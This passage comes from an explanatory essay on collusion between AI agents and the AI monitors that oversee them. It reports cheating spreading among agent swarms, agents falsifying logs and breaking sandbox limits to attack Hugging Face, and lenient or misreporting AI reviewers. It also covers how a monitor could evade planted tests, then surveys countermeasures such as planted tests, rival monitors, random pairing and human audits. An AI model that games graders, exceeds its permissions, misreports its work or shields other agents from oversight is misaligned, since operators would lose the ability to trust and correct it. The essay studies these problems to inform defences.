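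The follow-up also reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs people use for real coding work. The behaviour is therefore less likely to have depended on the researchers' own software, although the company and the threatened shutdowns were still fictional.

### Cheating that spreads through a group

In larger groups, a copy can learn misconduct from others as well as excuse it. Google DeepMind saw this when it set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had instructions not to cheat, according to Clark in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*. They could post on a bulletin board, send private messages and read a shared library of accepted proofs.

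After about an hour, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader, which accepted that agent's fraudulent proofs. The proofs went into the shared library, where other agents studied and copied them. Within 27 minutes, the grader had wrongly marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

Nine of the 100 agents exploited the flaw without hesitation, and another five refused at first but later joined in. Twenty-four objected by warning other agents, filing bug reports, proposing repairs or stopping work in protest. The other 62 never noticed it because the problems ran out so quickly.

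This was also a test of copies, since the agents had the same weights and differed mainly in their assigned personas and in what they had seen. They still did not all act alike. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 (63%) objected. If three monitors each noticed a problem and independently had a 63% chance of objecting, the chance that none would object would be about 5%. In the swarm, though, the choices were not independent, because some agents started cheating after they saw others succeed.

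The five that changed sides had two main reasons. They saw cheats that had been accepted into the library and concluded that the warning against cheating was a bluff. They were also losing the competition, because only the first agent to submit a proof got credit for a problem, and cheaters took the remaining problems while honest agents spent time and computing power on proofs.

The objections did not stop the cheating, because no one could act on them in time. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that nobody monitored the complaints channel during the run, and that the researchers read the messages afterwards. The agents themselves could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise a cheat. A hospital chain with 24 honest monitors would have the same problem if nobody read their alarms.

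The Next Web adds that the behaviour recurred across independent runs. But DeepMind had set out to study collaboration and presented a case study. The percentages describe one model under one set of rules, with no comparison group in which credit worked differently. At least one objector also guessed that the problems were a test of alignment, which may have affected its behaviour.

#### What makes agents copy a cheat

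*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separates some of the causes through 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, and only code that broke the rules could pass. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed.

When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it included a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of those who saw it cheated. Every OpenAI model in the study showed this effect, as did two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

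In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation concludes that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups. Anderson also warns that misbehaviour prompted by what agents read may be correlated across instances. Vaid's results fit both points. Testing gpt-5.6-luna alone would have indicated almost nothing about how it behaved in a team.

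Whether cheats were accepted also affected how often agents cheated. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Among agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as a sign of what the system allowed, much as some of DeepMind's agents did. Seeing a cheat also showed them a method that worked, which may be why many copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record.

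In one experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 workers (34%) who saw those cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, went on to cheat themselves. If five workers read each rejected cheat and each had a 34% chance of copying it, one cheat would lead to 1.7 more on average, and cheating would grow even though the reviewer caught almost all of it. The recursive redundancy argument assumes that repair is faster than spread. Here, catching a cheat did not repair the damage, because the cheat stayed in the record for others to read.

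The reviewer had also read the cheats but rejected them. A system that only judges may be less likely to imitate what it reads than one that has to produce its own work. If so, a separate reviewer would be safer than B, which reads A's purchasing decisions and then goes back to its own rotas. Vaid did not compare the two roles directly, so this is only a plausible reading of the result.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning when the cheat was unlabelled.

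Handing the work to a fresh agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the difference disappeared. This supports regular resets, although short notes on one programming problem are a milder test than four years of A's notes.

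Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted cheat raised the share of cheating agents to 30% in three rounds after the first exposure. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always carry over. Every task involved a faulty programming test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

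### Unauthorised communication in June and July 2026

Similar behaviour has appeared outside planned studies of groups. In two incidents, OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate that the company had not intended.

#### The public wiki

In June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a little-known German wiki as a message board. According to Clark, their task was to find information on the web, and they were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them. They asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions.

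The blogger Simon Willison dates the first test edits to 11 May and the surge to 16 June, after which agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When a human moderator began deleting pages, agents made backup copies and told other agents where to find them. Activity stopped on 22 June, probably because OpenAI intervened, but resumed in one last burst at the start of July.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages and 3,700 names that agents chose for themselves, while TechSpot describes a published dataset of 14,666 edits and 3,103 names. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

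Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteer researchers soon found more sites where agents had apparently gathered. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers believe these agents were a separate group from those in the July incident.

The wiki agents had an obvious reason to cooperate, since each could do better on its own task by using the others' answers. The incident shows that agents will share forbidden help, but it doesn't show that a monitor would conceal it, because these agents were assigned to find information, not to monitor one another.

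#### The July attack

The July incident was far more serious. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let researchers from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems, examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

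The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a way to cheat, and one of them left a message asking others for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. They then divided up research, appointed coordinators and agreed on rules for shared equipment. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

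Some agents took risks for the group that could only hurt their own scores. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little computing budget left or no hope of a valid score, and pressed them to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks. Several of those recruits crashed or ended their runs while supplying useful information. Individual gain alone does not explain this well, because an agent with nothing left to win could have stopped.

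More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack grew soon joined the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. In DeepMind's swarm, by contrast, most agents that noticed the cheating objected. The two groups are only loosely comparable, because agents came to the message board while looking for ways to cheat, whereas DeepMind's swarm included all the agents. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some cases, which one researcher thought could explain their readiness to follow requests.

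About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood each other's messages at once, even when the messages seemed to contain too little context. They suggest that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, may share context without stating it. This is some evidence that copies have the ability tacit coordination requires, though these agents were also exchanging messages. Such shared context would make messages between copies harder for a human overseer to follow than messages between unrelated models.

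The agents also tried to make the records of their own actions misleading, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small trials. In the cases they saw, the false entries were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. A monitor that relied on the same records would still have had false information.

#### An AI reviewer of the attack

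The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was itself an example of AI monitoring, because they used GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. In the main set of 1,196 transcripts, about one in ten came from Sol and the rest from OpenAI's internal model, so Sol was mostly reviewing another model from the same company and partly reviewing other instances of itself.

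Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second instance check the case, it suggested the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

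A lenient monitor would behave this way, and the second opinion from the same model made the result worse. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out, and they worried that reading the transcripts might itself make collusion more likely. Sol also made mistakes that protected nobody, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, so poor judgement may explain much of the leniency. Without a comparison between Sol's reviews of its own model and its reviews of unrelated ones, we cannot tell how much came from familiarity.

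### Bias, imitation, incentive or collusion

Much of the behaviour in these studies has simpler explanations than collusion.

The clearest case of bias is the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. The same model rejects the same patch in a fresh conversation, which a monitor with a settled plan to protect the patch would have no reason to do. They warn from this result that ruling out a deliberate plot does not rule out failures that look like collusion, and that finding such a failure does not prove a plot. Sol's charitable summaries are probably also a case of bias, though this is less certain.

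Imitation explains most of Vaid's results. The agents gained little by copying a cheat that the record had already marked as rejected, and many of them followed the rule on the next problem. In DeepMind's swarm, the agents that changed sides learned the method by imitation, but they also had an incentive, because they were losing the competition by working honestly. A shared incentive is also enough to explain the wiki, where agents exchanged answers that helped them all.

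The July attack went further. Many agents knowingly cooperated in something dangerous against the operator's wishes, and some gave up their own chances to help the rest, but none had the job of monitoring the others. In the peer-preservation study, the model did have to evaluate its peer, which had done nothing dangerous, and it sometimes misreported what it found, more so when it thought nobody was watching.

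So none of these cases combines an assigned monitor, dangerous conduct and a knowing decision to conceal it. If B approved one of A's bad orders, the hospital chain could submit the order to B again in a fresh conversation, without the record of earlier approvals and with nothing at stake for either copy. If B then rejected it, that would suggest bias, imitation or incentive had caused the first approval. A second approval would be harder to interpret, because B might be colluding or might share A's mistaken idea of a good order.

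## Measures against collusion

The hospital chain can learn more from an order that it wrote itself, because it then knows whether B should report it. Such an order is a *planted test*, a staged case of bad conduct that shows whether a monitor reports it. Only the overseer knows that the case is staged. Planted tests make collusion less attractive because B can't be sure that a bad order really came from A, so it can't safely stay silent.

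### Planted tests

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows how an overseer can use such tests to pay a monitor whose effort nobody can see. In the example that opens an earlier version (Rahman, 2010), a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night and report any mismatch. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays a flat wage, he has no reason to lie or to count. Rahman proposes that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

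In the general version, the overseer usually asks a worker to work but occasionally, in secret, asks it to shirk. The overseer rewards the monitor when the monitor's report matches the secret request. Suppose the hospital chain tells A to place a bad order one time in ten. Checking an order takes B 1 unit of computing time, which it would rather spend on its rotas. B earns 2 units for approving an ordinary order, 20 for reporting a planted one and nothing for a wrong answer.

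- If B checks every order, it gains 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 2.8 per order on average.
- If B approves everything without looking, it gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
- If B rejects everything without looking, it gains 0.1 × 20 = 2.

Checking is more profitable than blind approval only if the reward for catching a planted order exceeds the cost of checking divided by the share of orders that are planted. The reward must be more than 10 times the cost of checking if the chain plants one order in ten, and more than 1,000 times if it plants one in a thousand. Rare tests therefore need very large rewards, and Rahman acknowledges that real payments may have a limit.

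The contract pays B for matching the chain's request, not for telling the truth. If A places a bad order on its own initiative and B reports it honestly, the report doesn't match and B earns nothing. But B doesn't know which bad orders the chain planted. If one order in a thousand is truly bad, about 99% of the bad orders B sees are tests, so reporting one earns B 19.8 on average and approving it earns 0.02. B will therefore report every bad order, and the chain can investigate any that it did not plant.

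Rahman gives many examples of covert tests in use. Airport security managers superimpose pictures of bombs on inspectors' screens. Police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether they handed in the full amount. In New York, honest officers joined corrupt groups as informants. There were few of them, but nobody could be certain who would keep silent. The informants are the closest parallel to collusion between copies, because B would have to consider that an offer from A might come from the operator. These examples show that organisations find such tests practical, but not how much misconduct the tests prevent.

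#### Tip-offs and recognisable tests

When the chain asks A to place the bad orders, A knows which ones are tests. If A tells B, B earns 3.8 per order without checking anything, builds up a perfect record and can approve A's real thefts. Rahman calls the failure to prevent collusion a notable weakness of these contracts. He shows that the payments can be adjusted so that the worker has no reason to tell the monitor the truth, but with only one worker, the monitor can always buy the information. Two copies that share a goal could share it without any payment. The restaurant version is safer because Ann takes the money herself and no waiter knows about it. The chain could likewise slip a false order into B's queue without telling A.

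B may also recognise a test without help. Suppose B colludes whenever it thinks an order is real, and it recognises 90 of 100 planted bad orders as tests. It reports those 90 and approves the other ten, so its measured detection rate is 90%, but it would approve every real bad order that it believed was real. Some models in the peer-preservation experiments behaved somewhat like this, grading accurately only when they thought people were watching.

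The most important tests are the hardest to stage. The chain can fake a purchase from an unlicensed supplier, but it can hardly pretend that its main bank account has been emptied. Rahman suggests that tests can be made harmless, for example by asking the worker to change the colour of his socks. Such a test would show that B is paying attention, but not that it would report a theft.

An operator who finds a colluding monitor still has to decide what to do with it. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) found that retraining a monitor on the kinds of collusion the operator has caught leaves some of the uncaught kinds in place.

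#### A monitor that wants the outcome

Rahman proves that a single payment scheme can work whatever the monitor's preferences are, provided that there is a limit to what the monitor could gain by breaking the rules and the overseer knows that limit. If B wants A's plan to succeed, the chain probably doesn't know how much B would gain from it.

Tests can still deter such a monitor to some extent, because one that fails a test loses its post and can't help A later. If B thinks that 99% of bad orders are tests, staying silent is worthwhile only if it values one real success more than 99 times as much as keeping its post. That would deter B from covering up ordinary thefts, but not from covering up a bad order that it was sure was real and that would leave the chain unable to remove B afterwards.

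### A second monitor with a reward for exposing the first

In Tirole's model, the owner has to pay the supervisor more for an honest report than the agent would pay to prevent one. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) found a cheaper method for an owner who can send two supervisors and trusts neither. Both supervisors see the truth and hold proof of it. If their reports differ, the owner rewards the one who presents the proof and penalizes the other.

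Suppose A gains 10 if both B and another monitor, C, hide what they found. A can pay them at most 10 in total, so each can expect no more than 5. The owner sets both the reward for exposing the other monitor and the penalty at 6. The table shows what B receives, followed by what C receives.

| | C reports A | C stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| B reports A | 0, 0 | 6, −1 |
| B stays silent | −1, 6 | 5, 5 |

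B and C each do better by reporting A, whether or not the other does, so both report it and the owner never has to pay the reward. With a single monitor, the owner would have to match the full 10 and pay it every time the monitor produced proof. Collusion requires that each monitor can count on the other's silence, and the arrangement removes that condition.

This measure works less well for copies. Kofman and Lawarrée say that the two supervisors must not communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if they play the game repeatedly. The hospital chain's copies work together for years. They may also be able to coordinate without messages, as in the prisoner's dilemma between twins. If B and C follow evidential decision theory, silence is better for both once the chance that they choose alike exceeds 58%. Raising the penalty from 6 to 100 lifts that threshold to about 95%, which might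 be enough to prevent collusion between monitors from different makers but perhaps not between two fresh copies of one file.

#### Sending the second monitor only sometimes

Checking everything twice is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether an owner could send the second monitor only some of the time and compensate with a heavier penalty. If the monitors never learn who came first, even an unlimited penalty may not prevent collusion, because when each expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to be exposed and penalized. Always telling them doesn't work either, because the agent can then pay the later monitor as much as the reward and the earlier one hardly anything.

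The owner can prevent collusion by sometimes telling the second monitor that it is second, without letting the agent know. A monitor that knows it is second also knows that the first one lied, so it can claim a guaranteed reward and will refuse any smaller bribe. The agent can't tell which kind of monitor it faces, and offering the larger bribe every time isn't worthwhile. Suppose the owner sends a second monitor half the time and informs it half of those times. By Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas, a reward of 9 and a penalty above 21 then prevent collusion. If the owner sends a second monitor half as often, the penalty must be about four times as large.

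Punishing the agent heavily can give it more reason to collude. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Kofman and Lawarrée showed that raising a manager's penalty also raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor. If the hospital chain deletes any copy it catches, rather than only resetting it, A has more reason to offer B something in return for its silence.

Rewards are also partly wasted on monitors that would have told the truth anyway. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), the owner can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and has to reward both for refusing bribes, so deterring collusion isn't always worth the cost. An AI company might decide the same about minor irregularities, but not about dangerous drift.

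The scheme assumes that monitors want rewards and fear penalties. If B and C both want A's plan to succeed, they will stay silent and accept the small risk of being exposed. If only B does, C will expose the plan, and may not need a reward to do so. The second monitor is then useful only because its goals might differ from B's.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that rules of this kind change what monitors report comes from factory audits in Gujarat, India. The state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the cost of taking the required samples, so some auditors presumably made up their numbers. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues,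 auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they assigned about half of them to the new rules at random. For those plants, the researchers made four changes:

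- They drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same plants, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

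Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new rules cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms. The plants also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that ran the trial, puts the fall in emissions at 28%. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across the state, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any choice.

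The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. On their own, repeat readings would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be hired, as would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the work. The researchers also relate the repeat readings to Rahman's idea. Pollution varies on its own, so the regulator didn't need to stage anything to check whether an auditor had measured it.

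The clearest lesson for the hospital chain is that A must have no say in who reviews it. Language models seem to prefer lenient reviewers. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models that could decide whom to tell about their own misbehaviour told human reviewers less often the stricter those reviewers were, and almost never told the strictest.

The Gujarat auditors, however, wanted money and had no particular desire to see rivers polluted. The trial is good evidence about monitors that can be swayed by money, but it provides no evidence about monitors that share the aims of those they inspect.

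### Watchdogs and informers among AI systems

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to apply such incentives to AI, in *Safety Cases*, a report on how developers could justify claiming that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. They call the idea *coup-proofing*, after the methods governments use to stop their own soldiers from seizing power. Some systems act as "watchdogs" over the "workers" and one another. A watchdog is rewarded if it convincingly demonstrates that another system attempted something unacceptable, and punished if its report is invalid.

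Clymer and colleagues give a condition for incentives like these to deter an AI. Let *D* be the value to the AI of behaving normally, *S* the value of succeeding at something unacceptable, *C* the value of being caught and *p* the chance of being caught. The AI will behave if

*D* > (1 − *p*)*S* + *pC*.

Clymer and colleagues consider an AI trained to care only about a score between 0 and 1. It receives 0.9 by default, 0 if it is caught misbehaving, and at most 1 if it misbehaves successfully. A chance of being caught just above 10% is then enough to deter it. For an AI that cares about the outcome, suppose normal work is worth 1, being caught 0 and success 1,000. The chance of being caught would then have to exceed 99.9%, so watchdogs that miss one case in twenty would be far from sufficient. Clymer and colleagues limit their confidence in the approach because it depends on knowing what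 the AI wants.

Rewarding watchdogs for valid reports raises two further problems: watchdogs and workers might cooperate to collect higher rewards, and people have to verify the accusations. If a watchdog gains 10 for a valid report and loses 10 for an invalid one, it should report only when it thinks people are more likely than not to uphold the report. It would report a payment to a secret account, which shows in the bank's records. But it might not report a hospital's subtly harmful purchasing policy, even if it was sure of the harm, because it expected the managers not to follow the argument. People could mistake this silence for collusion when the reward scheme had caused it.

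#### Rewards for informers

Later proposals extend the idea to systems that take part in the collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from competition law, where the first company to confess to a cartel can escape punishment. MAN, for example, revealed the price-fixing cartel it belonged to with other European truck makers and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose the same for AI agents, with full immunity for the first to report and less for those that report later. Other agents could earn bounties for spotting collusion, or have looking for it as their only task.

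This removes the trust that collusion depends on, since each conspirator has to worry that another will confess first. Retaliation could restore that trust. A rule for pricing software, which Idowu and colleagues attribute to Banerjee, guarantees the income of the first program to stop colluding, but only if the others try to punish it. In theory, the guarantee is enough to make every program compete immediately, so nobody ever has to pay it.

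Bounties also create new ways to cheat. Two copies could take turns misbehaving and reporting each other. If a report earns 8 and the culprit's penalty is only 5, the pair gains 3 each time, so the bounty has to stay below the penalty. Penalties also require each agent to have a lasting identity. Idowu and colleagues point out that anyone can copy, alter or restart an AI agent very easily, and the new version has no track record to lose.

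Evidence that AI systems respond to such incentives is mixed. In a simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, simple pricing programs learned directly from a penalty for high prices, and their collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Language models that are only told about monitoring respond less. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents that someone would monitor their behaviour or reasoning generally reduced collusion only marginally, and in one case collusion increased.

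*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring an agent to deposit a bond before it takes on a high-stakes task. The agent loses the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. This gives an agent that wants to accumulate resources a reason to avoid misconduct, but one that expects its plot to bring far greater resources would accept the loss.

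### Different training, separate channels and random pairing

An operator can use rewards to try to outweigh the monitors' goals and relationships without changing them. The operator can also change who monitors whom and what the monitors know about each other, which would weaken several of the conditions Drexler listed.

Using a monitor with different training makes the monitor less likely to share A's goals and less able to predict what A will do. Clymer and colleagues recommend it for this reason. It also loses less of its effect than the other measures here when monitors seek particular outcomes rather than rewards, because a monitor with strong but different aims has no reason to help A. It helps even if the hospital chain's model had a bad goal before it was copied, since an outside model may not share that goal.

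Nobody can inspect the systems' goals to confirm that they differ, which weakens this measure. Two companies may train on similar text with similar methods, and even systems with different goals could make a bargain, as Yudkowsky warned. Diversity does have some experimental support. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and others in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and they ran on a greater variety of models. The outside monitor also has to be accurate enough for the benefits of diversity to outweigh its drawbacks.

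Separating the channels limits what A and B can tell each other. Auction designers use sealed bids because a cartel member can then undercut the agreed price without the others noticing in time. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI, such as having each agent decide once without seeing the others' choices, using fixed message formats instead of free text, and delaying or combining feedback. For example, B might receive A's order as a form listing only the supplier, price and quantity, which leaves less room for a tip-off or an appeal for leniency. But this also removes explanations that would help an honest B. Agents may still signal through the timing or order of their actions, and two copies with the same goal can collude without signalling.

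#### Drawing a new monitor for each order

Random pairing removes the long relationship that favours depend on. Suppose the chain has 20 monitors and two of them would cover for A. If one of those two is A's permanent partner, every bad order gets through. If the chain instead draws a monitor at random for each order, a bad order has a 10% chance of reaching one of the two, and five bad orders have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of all getting through.

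Random pairing also makes favours harder to return. With 20 possible partners, an agent meets the same one a twentieth as often, so it loses much less by breaking a truce like the one in Christiano's cookie example. The models in the peer-preservation experiments favoured partners they had worked well with, but B can't do this if the chain also hides A's name. Idowu and colleagues add that regulators rotate their staff because people who inspect one industry for years tend to adopt its outlook.

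Copies might get around random pairing by being lenient to every other copy, without keeping track of favors owed. If all 20 monitors started from a model with the same hidden goal, it makes no difference which one is chosen. Random pairing is therefore useful when only some monitors have gone wrong, even if those monitors care only about the outcome, because the copy being monitored can't choose to be paired with them.

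### Human audit of a sample

The measures so far are all meant to make the monitors more honest. An operator can also bypass the monitors by having people check some of the orders B approved, so that B is no longer the chain's only source of information.

The sample of orders to audit has to be at least partly random. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits in addition to those triggered by something suspicious, because agents that can predict scrutiny may behave well only when they expect it. Auditing 20% of orders, the rate in Gujarat, would probably catch repeated misconduct but miss a single bad order. At half an hour per check, it would take a chain with 10,000 orders a year about 1,000 hours. Because one disastrous order matters more than a hundred overpriced ones, it would be better to check all the largest orders and a small random share of the rest.

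The evidence an auditor examines matters as much as how often the auditor checks. In Gujarat, the engineering staff took their own samples at the plants instead of rereading the auditors' paperwork. The hospital's auditor should likewise count the boxes of saline and telephone the supplier, because A and B may have agreed on the paperwork, or A may have deceived B.

An audit doesn't depend on what B wants, so it still works against a monitor that cares about the outcome. But human auditors can only catch problems they recognise. They can find missing boxes, but may not see that a sensible-looking contract will leave the chain dependent on one supplier in three years. People can also be bribed or frightened. In a small survey by Clymer and colleagues, 17% of 30 people said they would not report a misbehaving AI that threatened to make them suffer later.

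### Who runs the tests

Someone has to write the planted orders, keep the list of them, draw the pairs and the sample, and rule on accusations. If another copy does all this, it becomes one more monitor that needs monitoring. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) analyses a chain of guardians who have no ethical motives, where each watches the one before and neighbours can make private deals to avoid punishment. In this model, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited.

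Rahman avoids this conclusion because his chain ends with a principal, such as Ann, who unlike the other monitors doesn't need to be monitored, since she already knows whether she took the money. She also loses money if the till is short, but that alone doesn't qualify someone for the role. Rahman shows that making the monitor the owner would fail, because the monitor would then have to pay the worker and would be better off never confirming that the work was done.

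Rahman also argues, in response to the regress, that some failures by a monitor don't need watching. If B departs from its instructions but its pattern of reports is the same as if it had obeyed, whatever A does, the reports are just as informative. Only departures that could change the reports matter, and planted tests can catch those. But it is demanding to require that the reports match for everything A might do. A monitor that reports every theft except one very large one would reveal its departure only in a case that the chain may never stage.

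A short program can draw the pairs and the audit sample, since neither job needs judgement, much as the regulator's software assigns auditors in Gujarat. A few people outside the purchasing department can keep the list of planted orders. Idowu and colleagues recommend that those who tune agents for performance should have no control over the thresholds for detecting collusion. The hospital's buyers are a poor choice for the same reason, since they get the credit for A's savings.

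Keeping AI out of rulings on accusations is harder, because the accusations may be too numerous or too technical for people to judge. Tomašev and colleagues would use AI judges for complex cases, but say that these judges need protection from manipulation, should come from independent bodies and must pass strict assessments. Those assessments would probably include planted cases, which people would have to prepare.

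Writing convincing tests may be the hardest job to assign. People could invent bad orders, but after four years A's purchasing may be so intricate that the invented ones would stand out. A copy of A could write better ones, but B might recognise them by working out what it would have written. An AI from another maker would be harder for B to predict. The chain could also plant real frauds by human buyers with the names and dates changed, though B may have read about the better-known ones in training.
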